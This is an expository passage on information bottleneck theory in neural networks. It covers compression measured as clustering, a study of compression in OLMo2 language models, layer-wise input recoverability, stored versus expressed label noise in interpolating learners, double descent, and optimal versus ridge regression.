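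Suppose noise is added to the output of a layer that receives four equally likely inputs, two from each class. If the four outputs are much further apart than the width of the noise, the layer conveys 2 bits about the input. If training moves the two outputs of each class so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable, the layer conveys only the class, which is 1 bit. Without noise, the four outputs would still be distinct after this training, and the layer would still convey 2 bits.

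Goldfeld and colleagues found in their experiments that I(X;Z) fell when representations of inputs from the same class clustered together. They showed that sorting outputs into intervals measures the same clustering, because nearby outputs fall into the same interval. *To Compress or Not to Compress* mentions a 2021 study that also found the decrease in mutual information to be essentially geometric.

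Clustering is a real change in the network, and it makes decoding easier. But the number of bits lost depends on the noise level or interval width that the researcher chose, so it is not a property of the network alone. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression may not cause generalisation. Reversible networks also support this, because they can classify images even though the input can be recovered exactly from their last hidden representation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* suggests that these networks separate relevant from irrelevant information and discard the irrelevant part only in the final classification step.

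### Language models

For years the evidence came from small networks and images. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, using saved versions of the OLMo2 models from different stages of training. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Scale each internal representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
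2. Compare it with a set of randomly chosen directions, and divide it among them, with larger shares for the closer ones.
3. Average these shares over all representations in a layer, and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat this for the representations that belong to one particular input token (a word or part of a word), and average the entropies over tokens.
5. Subtract the second entropy from the first, and average over layers.

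The result measures how much knowing the input token narrows down the direction of the representation. The same calculation with the next token in place of the input token gives the relevant information. Conklin and colleagues also used sequences of up to four tokens in place of single tokens. Longer contexts were impractical because most occur only once.

On 10,000 samples of web text, the 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the output, then slowly lost information about the input, starting roughly when its prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion model behaved similarly. The 1-billion model completed the first phase, but its measurements then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues call optimal compression. During compression, the 7-billion model kept its information about the output for single tokens but lost some of it for sequences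 of three or four tokens.

Conklin and colleagues judge optimality against the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), the limit set by the data processing inequality, though they acknowledge that the true information curve generally lies below it. They score each model by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z). In the noisy-bit example, flipping 40 per cent of the copied bits raises this ratio, even though the copy stays on the curve and becomes nearly useless for prediction. A higher ratio can therefore mean that a model has moved along the curve towards lower complexity, rather than closer to the curve.

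Two of the three scores still correlate with performance. Across 47 open-weight models and six benchmarks, average performance had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the ratio, −0.38 with complexity and a non-significant 0.08 with relevant information. Preference information, which measures how much the representations reveal about which of two responses people preferred, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. It also predicted how well models follow instructions, which the ratio did not. These are correlations across finished models that differ in many ways, so they cannot show that compression improved any of them.

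This work finds the two-phase pattern in much larger networks but does not show that they approach minimal representations. Its estimator groups similar directions, much as the intervals group similar outputs, so it also measures clustering. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a less orderly process in language-model training, in which the step that would improve prediction alternately agreed and conflicted with the step that would reduce another measure of entropy. The paper interprets this as repeated cycles of memorisation and compression.

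### What the architecture discards

Measured compression can also come from the architecture. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs usually loses information even if its weights are random. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) separated this effect from that of training in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's output. They then replaced that layer's trained weights with random ones and repeated the procedure.

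In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered fell from nearly 100 per cent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last, counting only layers that combine neighbouring positions. Networks with random weights lost almost as much, so the fall alone is not evidence that training causes strong compression. Averaged over layers, the decoder recovered less with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the nine plus four trained on smaller images), and the difference was at most 3 percentage points in nine of the 13. Recovery with trained weights ranged from 10 points lower than with random weights in AlexNet to 4 points higher in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

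The best predictor of recoverability was how many independent directions of variation the patches had relative to the number of outputs. Training had opposing effects on recoverability that partly cancelled. A layer's singular values determine how strongly it stretches different directions, and when Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights the same singular values as the trained ones, recoverability fell in all 13 networks. Copying the singular vectors, which are the directions themselves, raised it in 11.

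The study compares trained layers with random ones rather than early training with late training, so it cannot confirm or refute a compression phase. It measures recovered variance, which is not mutual information, and a more powerful decoder would recover more from the narrow layers. The study does show that a loss of input detail with depth is not evidence that training pushes the network toward minimal representations.

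### Every interpolating model stores the same noise

If networks do not reliably compress their inputs, compression cannot be the general explanation for why they generalise. Storing little about the training set cannot be either, since some models reproduce every wrong training label and still predict almost as well as possible. Nikolaou proves that all such interpolating models store exactly the same amount of label noise.

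Let x and y be the lists of training inputs and labels, and W the trained model. With the distribution of the data fixed, the labels can tell the model nothing new except their noise, so I(W;y|x) measures the noise it has stored. The proof is short:

1. By definition, I(W;y|x) = H(y|x) − H(y|x,W).
2. The n examples are independent, so H(y|x) = nH(Y|X).
3. Someone who has the model and the training inputs can run the model and read off every label. Hence H(y|x,W) = 0.

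Therefore I(W;y|x) = nH(Y|X). This is Achille and Soatto's overfitting term at its maximum. For a model that gets a fraction e of the training labels wrong, with k classes, Fano's inequality replaces step 3 and gives

I(W;y|x) ≥ n[H(Y|X) − h(e) − e log(k − 1)].

The inequality rearranges a 2020 result by Harutyunyan and co-authors that bounds the number of training errors. Nikolaou adds the exact value for interpolating models.

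He illustrates it with his earlier task of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant bits, where the label noise is 0.595 bits per example. With n = 4,096 training examples, an interpolating model therefore stores about 2,437 bits of noise. Nikolaou compared five learners. Two of them keep the entire training set:

- The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the most similar training input.
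- "Memorise-and-smooth", which Nikolaou constructed for this purpose, returns the stored label for an input from the training set. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same number from 0 to 7.

The others are a full decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees in sequence to correct the remaining errors). All five get about 0.1 per cent of the training labels wrong, because a few inputs occur twice with conflicting labels. By the inequality, these errors reduce the noise the models must store by only about 50 bits.

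### Why bounds on stored information cannot rank these models

The bound √[I(W;S)/(2n)] on the generalisation gap includes all of this stored noise. In Nikolaou's task, the noise amounts to 0.595 bits (0.413 nats) per example, so the bound is at least 45 percentage points for every interpolating model, however large the training set. The best learner's actual gap is about 15 points, nearly all of it unavoidable because label noise makes even a perfect rule wrong on 15 per cent of new labels.

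The rest of I(W;S) is information about the training inputs. It can differ between models, but it need not reflect how well they predict. Memorise-and-smooth and the nearest-neighbour rule are the clearest example. Both keep the same training set, so they have the same I(W;S), but their error rates on new data differ by 12 percentage points.

A refinement by Steinke and Zakynthinou has the same problem. They arrange 2n examples in n pairs, train on one example from each pair, and measure how much information the model contains about which examples they used. This is at most ln 2 nats per pair, whereas I(W;S) can be infinite. But Nikolaou shows that for an interpolating model it is at least half the squared test error per pair. Since label noise keeps the test error above zero, the measure grows in proportion to n for both good and bad models.

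The problem is that these bounds limit the gap between training and test error. An interpolating model has no training error, so its gap is its whole test error, including the part that no model could avoid. Ranking such models requires the excess risk, which is the test error minus the lowest possible error. Low information in the weights is therefore enough for a small gap, but a model can come close to the lowest possible error without it.

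### Expressed information

Nikolaou's alternative, the expressed information V(x), is the entropy of a learner's predictions at a new input x when it is trained repeatedly on fresh training sets. If every training set leads to the same prediction, V(x) is zero and no individual noisy label influences the prediction at x. A prediction that varies between training sets contains information about the particular set used.

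Two lookup tables for the noisy-bit example illustrate the definition. If the training set contains each of the 16 inputs once, the table's prediction at any x is a single noisy label, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and V(x) is 0.469 bits. If each input occurs three times and the table stores the majority label, the prediction is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and V(x) falls to 0.18 bits.

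With two classes, the connection to excess risk is exact. Let π(x) be the probability that the prediction at x differs from the learner's most frequent prediction there, so that V(x) = h(π(x)). If the most frequent prediction is the best one, the excess risk at x is

|2p(1|x) − 1| π(x),

where p(1|x) is the probability that the label is 1. The first factor is small where the label is almost a coin toss and a wrong guess does little harm. In the noisy-bit example it is 0.8. The two lookup tables therefore have excess risks of 8 and 2.2 percentage points, which gives the test errors of 18 and 12.2 per cent found earlier. If the most frequent prediction is wrong, 1 − π(x) takes the place of π(x).

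In the five-learner comparison, expressed information ranks the learners correctly:

| Learner | Stored label noise | Expressed information | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | about 2,437 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.001 |
| Random forest | about 2,437 bits | 0.045 bits | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | about 2,437 bits | 0.406 bits | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | about 2,437 bits | 0.642 bits | 0.125 |
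| Full decision tree | about 2,437 bits | 0.660 bits | 0.131 |

Memorise-and-smooth almost never uses its stored labels for new inputs, because a new input rarely matches one of the 4,096 in its table exactly. The nearest-neighbour rule uses a stored label for every prediction. The random forest is closer to memorise-and-smooth, because a vote among many trees cancels much of the noise that each tree has memorised. But where a learner's most frequent prediction is wrong, a vote among independently trained copies is wrong more consistently than a single copy.

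In terms of information, a learner that overfits benignly continues to store all the noise as the training set grows, but the noise stops affecting its predictions. In tempered overfitting, some of the noise still affects predictions. In catastrophic overfitting, even the most frequent prediction is wrong for a substantial share of inputs.

Nikolaou acknowledges that V is closely related to older measures of variance. For two classes, V increases with the probability that two independently trained copies disagree. So the observation that unstable predictions are bad predictions is not new. The information version adds a direct comparison between what a model stores and what it uses.

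### Good predictions are compressed predictions

Let F be the class that a learner predicts for a new input X. Its entropy splits into two parts:

H(F) = I(X;F) + the average of V(x).

The first part is the prediction's complexity, which is how much it depends on the input, and the second is how much it depends on the training set. In Nikolaou's task, the best possible prediction is the minimal sufficient output for classification error, which has a complexity of 1 bit and carries no information about the training set.

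Any learner whose excess risk tends to zero must approach this output. Predicting the less likely label adds to the excess risk, so the learner must agree with the best prediction on a share of inputs that tends to 100 per cent. By Fano's inequality, the two predictions then have nearly the same entropy, and V tends to zero. Complexity tends to 1 bit for memorise-and-smooth if the number of irrelevant bits also grows quickly enough. The nearest-neighbour rule's 1 bit of entropy splits into 0.405 bits of complexity and 0.595 bits of expressed noise.

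A good learner's final prediction is therefore compressed whether or not the learner stores a lot. However, this compression follows from good prediction, so the argument cannot explain why the learner predicts well. The argument also does not cover hidden layers, which may retain every detail of the input as long as the final output does not.

In earlier papers, Nikolaou had interpreted falling information in the outputs of gradient boosting as a sign of useful compression. On the noisy task, this measure again fell as boosting continued, reaching 0.12, but excess risk rose from 0.011 after 15 rounds to 0.050 after 200, and expressed information rose from 0.09 to 0.35 bits. On two datasets with almost noiseless labels, test error fell along with the measure.

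### Overparameterised networks and double descent

Having more weights than examples does not by itself make overfitting benign. Nikolaou also trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units until it fitted the noisy labels. As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, the network's expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits and its excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075.

Size did help in another experiment, which reproduced double descent. The model computes p random features of the input and fits only the weights that combine them. When several sets of weights fit the labels, training selects the smallest. The results below are for 512 examples with 20 per cent label noise.

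| Number of features | Excess risk | Expressed information |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.034 | 0.26 bits |
| 528 | 0.33 | 0.98 bits |
| 4,096 | 0.099 | 0.57 bits |

Near the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the wrong labels, and fitting them distorts its predictions everywhere. With more features, it can spread the noise over many directions. A small penalty on large weights removed both peaks. The largest model was still worse than the one with 64 features, so overparameterisation only partly offset the harm from interpolation.

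Expressed information is also useful for choosing between models. One can train two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the data and select the candidate whose copies agree most on unlabelled inputs. Nikolaou tested this in 225 trials with six kinds of interpolating model. The chosen model was on average 0.55 percentage points worse than the best available one, compared with 1.36 points when he chose using held-out noisy labels. Five-fold cross-validation did equally well but took four times as much computation. The agreement method failed when he added simpler models that could not fit the data, because copies that make the same mistakes still agree. He tested the method only on datasets of at most a few thousand examples.

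### Relevant and residual bits in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough that we can compare a learner with the best possible trade-off between learning the rule and storing noise. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2022), in *Information Bottleneck Theory of High-Dimensional Regression*, treat the training set S as the input, the unknown true weights θ as the target, and the fitted weights W as the representation. As in Achille and Soatto's analysis, I(W;S) splits into two parts, which Ngampruetikorn and Schwab call relevant information, I(W;θ), and residual information, I(W;S|θ). The residual information consists of the bits that encode noise in the training data. An optimal learner extracts a given amount of relevant information with as little residual information as possible. This is the bottleneck problem, and when the noise and the true weights are Gaussian, it has the solution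 that Chechik and colleagues found.

The solution treats each independent direction of variation in the training inputs separately. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio in one direction, the variance due to the true weights divided by the variance due to noise. The true weights explain a share s/(1 + s) of the variance in that direction, and this share is the direction's critical value. For a given weight β, the optimal learner ignores every direction whose critical value is below β.

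Ngampruetikorn and Schwab compare this optimum with randomised ridge regression, which penalises large weights and adds noise to the result to keep the information finite. Unlike the optimal learner, ridge regression uses every direction, including those that are mostly noise.

For example, suppose one direction has a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 and ten others have a ratio of 1/9, so the critical values are 0.9 and 0.1. Ridge regression with the penalty and noise that follow from Bayes's rule extracts 1.27 relevant bits and 1.15 residual bits. Of the residual bits, 0.69 come from the ten weak directions, which contribute only 0.07 relevant bits. The optimal learner obtains the same 1.27 relevant bits from the strong direction alone, with 0.55 residual bits, about half as many as ridge regression.

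Ngampruetikorn and Schwab also used results on large random matrices to find informational counterparts of double descent, some with more than one peak. Their analysis connects the bottleneck trade-off to overparameterised models and avoids the problems of estimating information in a deep network, but it covers only a linear rule with Gaussian noise.

Residual information measures storage, and storing noise need not harm predictions. For linear regression with more weights than examples, Nikolaou shows that how much label noise affects a new prediction depends on how the new input lines up with the directions in which the model stored the noise. A model can contain a lot of residual information and still predict well if the noise is spread over many directions along which new inputs hardly vary.
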